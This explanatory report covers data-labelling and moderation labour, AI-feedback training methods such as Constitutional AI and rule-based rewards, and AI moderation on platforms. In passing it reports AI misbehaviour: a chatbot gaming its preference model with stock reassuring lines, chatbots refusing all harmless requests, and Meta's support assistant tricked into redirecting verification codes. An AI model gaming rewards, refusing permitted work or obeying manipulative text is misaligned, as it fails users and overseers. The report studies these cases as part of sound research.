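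OpenAI had told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure. In response to the petition, OpenAI said that the work was challenging and that people should do it "humanely and willingly" (ITWeb Africa, *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*). It did not address the specific allegations. Sama replied that it had left content moderation in March 2023 and had never completed its pilot with OpenAI (The Standard, *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*).

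### Pay in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures come from several countries. Fairwork (2025) assessed Sama's annotation business using company documents and interviews with 32 workers. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives early results from a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, and Raymond (2026) surveyed about 700 in Egypt. The American figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 data workers by the technology union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity. For *Unveiling* (2026), part of the Data Workers' Inquiry series, Gebrekidan interviewed 11 current and former TikTok workers in London with a union's support.

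| Workers | Reported pay | Local comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sama staff in Kenya, lowest salary | 30,805 shillings ($238) a month | Above the legal minimum, below independent estimates of a living wage |
| Kenyan data workers, average from main employer or platform | 21,850 shillings a month for women, 26,107 for men | 94% of women and 72% of men reached the minimum for similar jobs |
| Egyptian platform workers, average | $58.76 a month | Minimum wage of $147 a month |
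| US data workers, median | $15 an hour | Minimum wage of $13.75 an hour in Missouri |
| TikTok workers in London | £23,000 to £25,000 a year | London Living Wage of £28,860 a year |

The Egyptian workers' monthly income was by far the lowest, probably because they had too few paid tasks. They spent an average of only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms and earned roughly $1.10 an hour. Someone earning the monthly minimum for a 40-hour week gets about 85 cents an hour, so the workers' hourly rate was probably above the minimum. That does little to help the three quarters of respondents who needed platform income to pay their bills.

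The American rate leaves out unpaid time, so workers earn less per hour than it suggests. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid them when no tasks were available. Someone who works the median 29 paid hours at $15 and waits three hours unpaid earns $13.59 an hour, less than Missouri's minimum wage. With eight unpaid hours, that falls to $11.76. About half of respondents also took unpaid qualification tests, which didn't always lead to work.

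Sama's lowest salary in 2025 was almost the same in dollars as what the OpenAI labellers had earned, including their bonus, about four years earlier. Fairwork confirmed that this salary was above the legal minimum, but found that Sama's calculation of a living wage left out food for dependants. In the WageIndicator survey, only two in ten men and no women earned enough to cover both living costs and the expenses of self-employment, such as internet access and insurance.

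None of these surveys represents the whole workforce. The American researchers recruited through social media and workers' networks, and the Kenyan survey took place during mass redundancies. A survey of American annotators by Oxford Economics (2025), published by the annotation company Scale AI, found that 94% had other professional or academic activities, which suggests that many treat annotation as a sideline. In the union's survey, by contrast, 45% had no other job. "Activities" covers more than jobs, but the two surveys probably also reached different people.

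### Whether the jobs pay more than the alternatives

Defenders of outsourcing argue that these jobs, even if poorly paid by American standards, are better than workers' alternatives. Comparing Sama's staff with other Kenyans can't test this, because the people Sama hires may already be more employable. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes a randomised trial that avoids this problem. The economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar took 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training and randomly assigned them to training alone, training with a referral for a job at Sama, or a comparison group.

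People who received both the training and the referral earned 37% more a month than the comparison group, and their unemployment rate was ten percentage points lower. Among women, the earnings gain was 60%. Training without the referral made no difference to earnings or employment after two and a half years. Sama's centre paid about $301 a month with benefits, roughly two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

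This is good evidence that a job at Sama raised people's incomes, and it counts against abolishing such jobs. It is much weaker evidence about work with harmful content, because Vota reports no results for health, and none for people who handled disturbing material. A wage can be better than a worker's alternatives and still include little or nothing for the risk of illness. Workers on the OpenAI project received a modest $70 a month extra for handling disturbing material. One moderator in London told Gebrekidan that TikTok had moved the team to more harmful content without raising their pay.

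The gain also depends on the job lasting. People who had left Sama were still earning more at the end of the trial, but they had left one at a time, and those who leave may be the most employable. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi in April 2026, after Meta ended a contract. By November the whole company was liquidating, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). The trial can't show what happens to wages when so many people with the same skills look for work at once.

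### Short contracts and the bench

When Fairwork assessed Sama, the company tied workers' contracts to the length of the client's project. It offered no permanent contracts, even after several years' service, and no severance pay when it chose not to renew. Between contracts, workers were "on the bench", waiting without wages or benefits for an offer that might not come. If a client sends less work, a firm with permanent staff has to keep paying them or pay to let them go, whereas a firm using fixed-term contracts can shift the loss to workers by waiting for the contracts to expire.

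Health cover also ends with the contract. Sama provided private health insurance to staff on fixed-term contracts but not to those on casual ones. A moderator who starts having nightmares in the fifth month of a six-month contract has a few weeks to get a diagnosis and begin treatment. If the contract lapses, the moderator loses their wages and has to pay for the rest of the treatment. Symptoms can continue long after the job ends, and many of the former Facebook moderators in Kenya were still unwell about a year after leaving.

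Workers told Fairwork that fear of being benched made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. Asking for help with a mental illness would be especially risky shortly before a contract renewal. Sama promised to keep grievance records out of renewal decisions, but Fairwork could not yet judge whether this worked.

Fairwork gave Sama 3 points out of 10. The score partly measures documentation, since a company gets no point for a standard it can't prove it meets. Sama had also refused to allow access to its offices or a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found its interviewees through unions, researchers and social media. The contract terms are well established, but the interviews can't show how many workers feared them. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) adds similar testimony from former moderators at an unnamed American outsourcing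 firm in Nairobi, one of whom spent months at a time without an assigned project.

### Quotas and unpaid time

The TikTok moderators in London said their target was at first 1,000 videos a day and later 172 an hour. The hourly target left 21 seconds for each video, including any time spent looking up a rule, and they mostly watched at double speed. They estimated that about 3% of the videos could be graphic, or 30 in a day of 1,000. They had to keep their accuracy above 90%. Scoring lower three times in a row could put them on a performance improvement plan, which one moderator described as a way of getting rid of people.

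A quota like this allows the same time for a dance video as for a video of a killing. A moderator who needs a few minutes away from the screen after watching the killing has to make up the time or accept a lower score. TikTok offered wellness sessions and therapy apps, but time spent on them didn't count towards a moderator's utilisation rate, the share of a shift spent reviewing. Using the support therefore lowered the moderator's rate, and many didn't use it.

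These accounts come from eleven people and were gathered with the backing of a union that wanted TikTok to recognise it. Gebrekidan cites no internal documents for the targets. But workers elsewhere describe the same conflict between targets and support. Some Sama workers told Fairwork that they had to attend wellness sessions or correct their work outside paid hours. In response, Sama changed its policy in 2025 to count both as paid time.

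On gig platforms, the time limit on each task often acts as a quota. One American worker described reviewing YouTube videos for rule-breaking and being paid for five minutes per video, even when a video lasted three hours. Another had two hours to make an AI model produce a harmful or faulty answer, and was paid nothing if the attempt failed. In both cases the client or platform misjudges how long a task takes, and the worker loses pay. A 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, found that 34% of their working time was unpaid.

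### Secrecy and warnings before hiring

Companies have legitimate reasons for confidentiality, since moderators see users' private messages and annotators may work on unreleased products, but their non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) often go much further than those reasons require. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, in comments reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, described European moderators' contracts as "NDAs disguised as work contracts". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that some contracts threaten harsh penalties for speaking out. Clients encourage this secrecy. Silva notes that Amazon checks whether the annotation firms on its cloud marketplace make employees sign NDAs, but found no sign that it checks their working conditions.

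Secrecy makes several other risks worse. Someone who can't describe a distressing video to a partner or friend loses a source of support. Workers who can't discuss their terms have trouble finding out that others earn more or have the same symptoms. Secrecy also makes the job harder to leave. An American worker said that non-disclosure agreements weakened job applications because applicants couldn't explain their previous work.

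Higher pay can compensate for a risk only if people know about the risk when they accept the job. James Oyange, a former moderator in Nairobi, said he had expected to work in customer service at a call centre (Cockerell, 2025, *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*). Employers differ in how they screen and warn workers. One of the London moderators had a psychological assessment before TikTok hired her, but said she still hadn't known what to expect. Scale AI told AFP (2025) that it always warns workers about disturbing topics and lets them stop a task at any time.

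Consent forms are common in the United States. In the union's survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign one for sensitive content. Most could refuse or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A worker at the outsourcing firm Telus, who had watched videos of people dying and cats being tortured, said that opting out might mean having no tasks. Someone paid by the task would then earn nothing. In the same survey, 62% said their employer provided no mental health support, and only 1% had a time limit on sensitive work.

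### What the workers' associations want

Kenya's Data Labelers Association had 1,100 members in June 2026. Its aims include better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to the harshest non-disclosure agreements, according to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Its leaders also support a pay floor that would cover the internet access, electricity and insurance that self-employed workers buy themselves. Moderators have organised separately. In 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT decided to register a union, and the African Content Moderators Union now campaigns for transparent contracts, psychological support and safer workplaces.

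A group of about 500 TikTok workers in London was seeking union recognition before the company announced redundancies there in August 2025. They wanted a say over moderation practices and mental health protection as well as wages. One worker said the campaign had lasted two years and accused TikTok of delaying the ballot.

Organising can raise pay, but it doesn't stop a client from leaving. American workers on a Google project at Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour in 2023, and Google ended the contract the following year. Google said it wanted greater efficiency, so the rise may not have been the reason. Fear of dismissal also discourages organising. Sama adopted a policy on freedom of association, but workers told Fairwork that they didn't dare to use it, and the company recognised no independent union.

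The Kenyan workers interviewed by AlgorithmWatch wanted better treatment, not an end to the jobs. But the work may be shrinking anyway. Platform labellers interviewed by the Australian research centre ADM+S all reported getting fewer tasks as AI improved, and said the remaining ones were harder and took longer.

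## How AI feedback replaces human harm labels in model training

Laboratories typically taught chatbots to avoid harmful answers by collecting tens of thousands of human comparisons between answers. In December 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Its method replaced the human comparisons about harm with a model that applied a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

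### Rewriting harmful answers

The method starts with a chatbot trained solely for helpfulness, using human feedback, so it tends to go along with harmful requests. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app for doing so. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be a crime. Next, they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advised against the hacking and warned of legal trouble.

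The researchers wrote 16 principles of this kind, each pairing an instruction to criticise with an instruction to rewrite. The answer to each harmful prompt went through four rounds of criticism and rewriting, each using a randomly chosen principle. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on the rewritten answers, training it further until it gave similar answers straight away. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

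The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. The criticisms were often wrong. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and by the third rewrite the chatbot says theft is illegal and suggests food banks. In its fourth criticism, the chatbot says that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and it leaves out the illegality in the fourth rewrite. In large models, criticising a response before rewriting it made no noticeable difference to how harmless the rewrite was. Bai and colleagues kept the step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, but that benefit is modest when the reasoning is unreliable.

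### Training on a model's preferences

In the second stage, the fine-tuned chatbot writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one of 16 principles for choosing between them. Under one principle, it should choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers take the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to one. If A then has 0.8 and B has 0.2, the comparison gets a soft label of p = 0.8, whereas a hard label would record only that the model preferred A.

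The soft labels train a preference model, which gives a score to any single answer. Let Δ be A's score minus B's. The function σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) turns that difference into the preference model's own estimate of the probability that A is better. Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

−[p log σ(Δ) + (1−p) log σ(−Δ)]

If p = 0.8 and Δ = 1, the preference model puts the probability that A is better at σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313, or about 0.51. Training will widen the gap slightly, because the loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 at Δ = 1.39, where the estimate is 0.8. If the gap grew to 3, the loss would rise to 0.65. With a hard label of 1, a wider gap would always lower the loss, so training would push the preference model's estimate towards 1 even though the feedback model's was only 0.8.

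Soft labels worked much better than hard ones in the experiments. When the researchers let the feedback model reason in writing before choosing an answer, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. They got better results by restricting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, so that even the strongest preference corresponded to a score gap of only about 0.4. Without that limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

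In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the preference model scores the chatbot's responses. The preference model also learns from human comparisons of helpfulness, because a chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but unhelpful.

### The human work that remained

The paper's summary says that the method works "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs". That is accurate for the labels used in training, but people still did a great deal of other work. Bai and colleagues give enough figures to count it:

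| Work | Done by people | Done by models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts for rewriting and comparison | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Extra harmful prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 491,142 |
| Harmlessness comparisons for training | 0 | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons for training | 135,296 | 0 |
| Harmlessness comparisons for the final evaluation | 8,135 | 0 |
| Helpfulness comparisons for the final evaluation | 10,274 | 0 |

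People wrote 23% of the harmful prompts in the first row, or 6% of all the harmful prompts once the extra ones are included. They also made about 43% of the comparisons that trained the preference model, and judged only helpfulness in those comparisons. The researchers wrote the principles, the worked examples for the models, and 217 new test questions, most of them about subtle harms.

### Labels saved and exposure saved

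Each harmlessness comparison involves two answers, so 182,831 comparisons would have required workers to read more than 365,000 answers. That number overstates the exposure saved, because Anthropic might never have paid people to make so many comparisons. The answers were also probably milder than those a worker sees when testing a chatbot trained only to be helpful, because they came from a chatbot that had already learned from the rewrites.

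Writing a harmful prompt exposes the worker to harmful content, as does reading the reply. The human-written prompts came from sessions like those that *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes, in which workers tried to provoke the chatbot and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. These workers had therefore already made the comparisons that the new method was meant to avoid. Bai and colleagues left those labels out, but the experiment spared nobody any exposure for these 42,496 prompts.

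A laboratory can reuse its prompts for its next chatbot, but it needs new comparisons because the answers will be different. It also needs new comparisons whenever its rules change. With human feedback, each round exposes workers to harmful material again, whereas a feedback model can relabel everything under a new principle. Avoiding these later rounds is probably the larger benefit of AI feedback, but the number avoided depends on how often the laboratory would have paid for them.

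The final evaluation again exposed people to harmful content. Workers wrote the user's side of each conversation and compared two replies at every step. Some of the chatbots they tested had no harmlessness training and had become more likely to help with dangerous requests as their training went on.

### Whether AI labels work as well

In that evaluation, workers judged the chatbot trained with AI feedback to be less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. The comparison was not entirely even, because the second chatbot was trained to one standard and judged by another. The workers who produced the older labels had chosen between replies on harmfulness alone, which favoured evasive ones such as "I can't answer that". The evaluators were told to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The result is good evidence that principles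 are easier to update than a stock of labels, but weaker evidence that a model recognises harm better than people do.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compares reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) more directly. The researchers trained the same small chatbot in two ways, once with existing human preference labels and once with labels from a larger model. Human evaluators preferred both versions to the original chatbot at almost the same rates. In summarising, they preferred the AI-feedback version 71% of the time and the human-feedback version 73%, and in helpful dialogue the rates were 63% and 64%. On harmful prompts, they rated 88% of the answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% before either.

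The human harm labels came from a dataset that Anthropic had published earlier, so the 12-point lead was measured against only one group of workers, who followed one set of instructions. Even so, the finding removes the main practical reason for having people label harm, especially as the paper estimates that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. That estimate excludes the cost of the prompts and the final human ratings.

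AI labellers tended to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, particularly when the labelling model was small. Lee and colleagues therefore had the model compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. They also tried training without a preference model, with the labelling model rating each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. This matched or beat the standard method on summarising and helpfulness. But the ratings go straight into training, so people have no labelled dataset to sample afterwards unless the developers record the scores.

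### Rules in place of ratings

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted tighter control for OpenAI's chatbots. They broke the company's kind of policy into simple statements about an answer that are either true or false, for example that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's morals or that it complies with at least part of the request. A model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. A weighted sum of those probabilities is added to the ordinary helpfulness score:

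total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a number taken from the grader's estimates and each w is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt. For a request the chatbot should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and an answer containing the forbidden material. Software then adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the answers in the order the rules required, and nobody had to read the forbidden answers for this step.

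The researchers still had to check the grader, which they did by labelling 518 answers themselves as gold labels and adjusting the grader's instructions until it agreed with those labels. For comparison, they also trained a chatbot on human safety labels. Experienced annotators took the same set of about 6,700 prompts, generated four answers to each, roughly 27,000 in all, and rated them from 1 to 7. Their instructions called for a wide spread of ratings, and any answer with forbidden content was to be rated 1, so the task encouraged them to produce bad answers as well as good ones.

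The 518 answers are less than 2% of what the annotators handled, the clearest measure of reduced reading in any of these papers. Some of the remaining exposure moved to OpenAI's researchers, who also read about 1,060 answers in a final blind evaluation. Its results were as follows:

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness feedback only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
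| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into one score, which is 97.1 for rule-based rewards and 91.7 for human labels. The score gives equal weight to refusing a harmless question and producing forbidden content. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real users, automated checks found forbidden content in about 4% of answers after rule-based training and 0.2% after training on human labels. A laboratory mainly worried about severe harm could reasonably prefer the chatbot trained on human labels.

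The chatbot's excessive caution came partly from how the human labels were collected. The first version trained on them refused every harmless request in the test, because only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal marked as a bad answer. The researchers had to add such refusals by hand and retrain the chatbot. By contrast, a reward based on a written rule penalises any unnecessary refusal.

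### Teaching the policy itself

Constitutional AI uses its principles to produce labels, but the chatbot never learns the principles as text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the safety policy directly to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI starts with a model trained only for helpfulness and places the relevant part of the policy before each prompt. The model reasons about the policy and answers. A second model that can also read the policy filters out poor examples.

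OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the judging model is again given the policy and scores the answers. People write the policy, and the prompts need sorting into categories such as self-harm or crime, but the process needs no human-labelled reasoning or answers. OpenAI reported that its o1 model reached the ceiling on many of the company's hardest safety tests.

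Classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs can also learn from generated examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic uses a list of restricted and permitted kinds of content to produce labelled examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier, relies on a similar document that also describes related but legitimate activities for each harmful behaviour, such as journalism or support for victims. Its developers generate harmless examples that share the vocabulary of the harmful ones.

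OpenAI's 2022 classifier relied on people to judge whether passages were harmful. With synthetic data, a developer can ask a model for a threat against a religious group and label the result before anyone reads it. The label will be wrong if the model writes something else, and invented threats may differ from the ones real users send, so testing against people still matters. The subtitle of *Constitutional Classifiers* refers to thousands of hours of red-teaming, although Bai and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that developers might no longer need "an army of human red teamers".

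### What laboratories reported in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, AI feedback was used for much more than choosing between two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it also came to be used for automated evaluation and for rewards based on rubrics, which are written marking schemes for tasks with no single correct answer.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, using AI models to judge both safety and helpfulness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that one model scores how well an answer follows the policy, another scores how useful it is, and the reward is the two scores multiplied together. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets a reward of 0.45, while a more cautious answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6. A seriously unsafe answer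 scores zero for safety, so it gets no reward however useful it is.

Although the training relied on AI judges, people still helped with the evaluation. Each of four versions of the chatbot answered about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times, and models graded the roughly 144,000 answers. To check these grades, Yuan and colleagues recruited outside reviewers for 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. There were two sets of comparisons, and three to five people judged each comparison. If both sets covered all 2,000 prompts, the reviewers made between 12,000 and 20,000 judgements, more than the 8,135 harmlessness comparisons in the evaluation of Constitutional AI.

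Other developers' methods vary. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a safety reward model for DeepSeek-R1 on 106,000 prompts annotated as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b went through deliberative alignment. Smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs have no documented safety training of their own.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it at several stages of training. The 2022 experiment used short principles drawn at random, whereas the new document explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write conversations and suitable answers and to rank possible answers, producing data that can be used to train later versions.

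People still do some of the work. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report that Anthropic published with the model, workers on data platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Preference selection means choosing between answers, and could involve judging harm as well as helpfulness. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists synthetic data and preference data but doesn't give the number of human labels, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for a 2026 model that they can make from the 2022 paper.

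### Judgements inherited from earlier labels

AI feedback can still depend partly on human labels. In the experiments with rule-based rewards, a moderation model selected the harmful prompts. OpenAI had trained that model in much the same way as its 2022 classifier, which learned from human annotators. The grader had also learned from human examples how to follow instructions. If annotators consistently misread a dialect as abusive, both models could repeat the mistake.

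More models can come between human annotators and the final classifier. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes classifiers that learn from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 to explain their decisions before making them. They outperformed classifiers that gave only a label, especially on difficult test cases. But whoever annotated DeepSeek's 106,000 safety prompts may also have influenced these decisions, and the classifiers' developers don't need to look at those annotations. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) likewise attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base models they were built on.

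This objection applies less to Constitutional AI than to its successors. For most of the experiments, its feedback model was a plain language model, trained to predict text and never trained on human harm labels. Its judgments of harm still came from what people write, but not from the decisions of a particular group of paid workers.

Written rules can also correct bad judgements inherited from human labellers. Anthropic's earlier labellers had favoured evasive replies, but the company used new principles to train a chatbot that was almost never evasive, without new harm labels. At OpenAI, some annotators had preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. Correcting this takes one added sentence in a written rule, rather than relabelling the human ratings. But somebody has to notice the bad judgement before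 writing a rule against it.

Another remedy is to combine AI and human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same main title as the textbook, treats AI preferences as a possibly biased stand-in for human ones. It cites recent work that combines many AI labels with a few high-quality human labels and offers mathematical guarantees for recovering what people would prefer. Results in practice have been mixed, and Lee and colleagues saw no improvement over human feedback alone when they combined the two.

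Reusing old human judgements is less of a problem for workers' exposure to harmful content, because it helps spare people from making new ones. It matters more for accuracy and pay. Annotators such as those at Sama were paid once, however many later models may learn from their decisions.

### Mistakes that nobody reads

A worker who compares answers all day may notice a fault that nobody asked about. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release models that people have not thoroughly observed. When they trained their own chatbot for too long, for example, it began adding lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. The preference model evidently scored such replies well, and the researchers discovered the problem by reading some of them.

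AI graders also repeat their errors more consistently than people do. When a hundred annotators each make occasional slips, many of them cancel out. A single grader that misreads a coded insult will probably misread it every time, and reinforcement learning will push the chatbot towards whatever the grader wrongly rewards. OpenAI's smallest grader agreed with the researchers' gold labels on only 43.8% of the statements it checked, and its largest on 93.6%. The largest grader's errors, on about 6% of statements, would matter little if scattered, but a good deal if concentrated on one kind of request. Mu and colleagues warn that moving feedback from people to models could magnify the models' biases, and recommend measuring those biases and using human data alongside AI feedback.

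Anthropic made its preference model more robust by averaging over 16 principles, and Google reduced bias by swapping the order of answers. Neither defence helps if the model misunderstands the material, so human evaluation remains necessary. In a policy memo, Anthropic (2023) likewise describes Constitutional AI as no substitute for robust testing before release.

The evaluation of GPT-5 supports that approach up to a point. The outside reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, yet they agreed with the AI graders that the new model was safer than its predecessor, rating 90% of its answers safe compared with 85% of the older model's. But they judged only answers to prompts about illicit behaviour, while AI graders alone assessed those about hate speech, erotic content and private information. This spared the reviewers some unpleasant material, but it also meant that no outside reviewer checked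 the graders' judgments on those subjects.

Small human evaluations are likely to miss rare faults. The blind test of rule-based rewards covered about 350 answers from each chatbot. If a fault affects one answer in 10,000, a sample that small has about a 3% chance of including it. Reviewers would have to read some 30,000 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once. They could read far fewer if software picked out the most suspicious answers, but a larger share of what they read would be harmful, as in the labelling for OpenAI's 2022 classifier.

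## How AI takes over moderation decisions on platforms

Social media platforms use software to sort billions of posts and choose which ones human reviewers read. A classifier scores each post, and the score determines whether software removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a reviewer, as the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, explains in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The platform sets an upper threshold for removing posts and a lower one for leaving them up, and reviewers get the posts that score in between.

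### Where to set the thresholds

In an invented example, a classifier scores a million posts a day:

| Score | Posts | Break the rules | Don't break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 970,000 | 1,000 | 969,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 16,000 | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 8,000 | 5,600 | 2,400 |
| Above 0.9 | 6,000 | 5,820 | 180 |

With thresholds at 0.1 and 0.9, people review the 24,000 posts in the two middle rows. Moving either threshold closer to the other shrinks that queue but leads to more automated errors. The figures below assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

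| Lower and upper thresholds | Posts people review | Violations people see | Wrongful removals | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 24,000 | 8,800 | 180 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 16,000 | 3,200 | 2,580 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 8,000 | 5,600 | 180 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2,580 | 4,200 |

Lowering the upper threshold to 0.5 cuts the queue by only a third but cuts the violations reviewers see by 64%. It also causes 2,400 more wrongful removals a day. Raising the lower threshold to 0.5 instead cuts the queue by two thirds but reduces exposure less, because 70% of what remains breaks the rules, up from 37%. If the platform then cuts its staff by two thirds, each remaining reviewer sees almost twice as many violations as before. A platform that mainly wants to save wages would therefore raise the lower threshold, while one that mainly wants to protect its reviewers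 would lower the upper one.

If the score p is the true probability that a post breaks the rules, the best thresholds follow from three costs. Suppose a wrongful removal costs W, a missed violation costs M and a human review costs R. Removing a post without review then costs (1 − p)W on average, and leaving it up costs pM. Review is worth paying for only when R is smaller than both, which gives the following rule:

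remove if p > 1 − R/W; leave up if p < R/M; otherwise review

If either kind of mistake costs ten times as much as a review, the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.1. If a mistake costs only twice as much, both thresholds are 0.5, so nobody reviews anything.

The result depends on whose costs the platform counts. When moderators pay for their own treatment, R is too low and the platform sends them too many posts. If including illness doubled the cost of a review, the thresholds would move to 0.8 and 0.2. When users bear the cost of wrongful removals, W is too low and software removes too much.

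Moving the thresholds only trades workload against mistakes. To reduce the workload without making more mistakes, a platform needs a system that can correctly decide more of the doubtful posts.

### What a language model changes

Conventional classifiers sometimes struggled with satire and changes in everyday language, as heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) notes. A large language model can apply the written policy to the doubtful posts that the classifier leaves in the queue. This can reduce the number of posts that go to human reviewers without changing the classifier's thresholds.

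Many platforms turned to automated moderation at the start of the pandemic. In April 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the change should be temporary. OpenAI proposed using GPT-4 to moderate content in August 2023, according to PYMNTS's *TikTok to Lay Off Content Moderators and Adopt AI-Powered Solutions*. In 2026, two Electronic Frontier Foundation staff members published an article titled *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026).

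The Oversight Board's co-chairs warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They also mention bias and hallucination, where a model makes something up.

People can also trick language models into making mistakes. Hackers took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send verification codes to a different email address, according to Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That assistant handled accounts, not moderation, and Meta said it had fixed the fault. But a model that moderates posts could be tricked in a similar way, because it has to process text written by people who want to get past it.

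### Meta's change in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years", deploying each one only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. It would also rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied moderators and describes the new tools as built on large language models.

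Meta said AI was better suited than people to "repetitive reviews of graphic content" and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would continue to make the riskiest decisions, including those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Experts would also design, train and evaluate the AI systems.

Handing over repetitive graphic reviews to AI could greatly improve reviewers' health, since moderators who saw distressing content every day had the worst scores in Spence and DeMarco's survey. Aswad and colleagues also list sparing reviewers the most odious material as a possible benefit of the plan. But the plan covers only "repetitive" reviews. That includes the hundredth copy of a known video of a killing, but not new footage that might be either news reporting or propaganda. Meta did not say how much graphic material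 falls into each group.

Four sources told the Financial Times in late June that Meta had sped up its plans and that language models were already handling about half of the cases that would otherwise have gone to human reviewers. Those cases are much less than half of all moderation decisions, because older software already made most decisions without human review. Reviewers' exposure to harmful content may have fallen by more or less than half, depending on which cases the models took.

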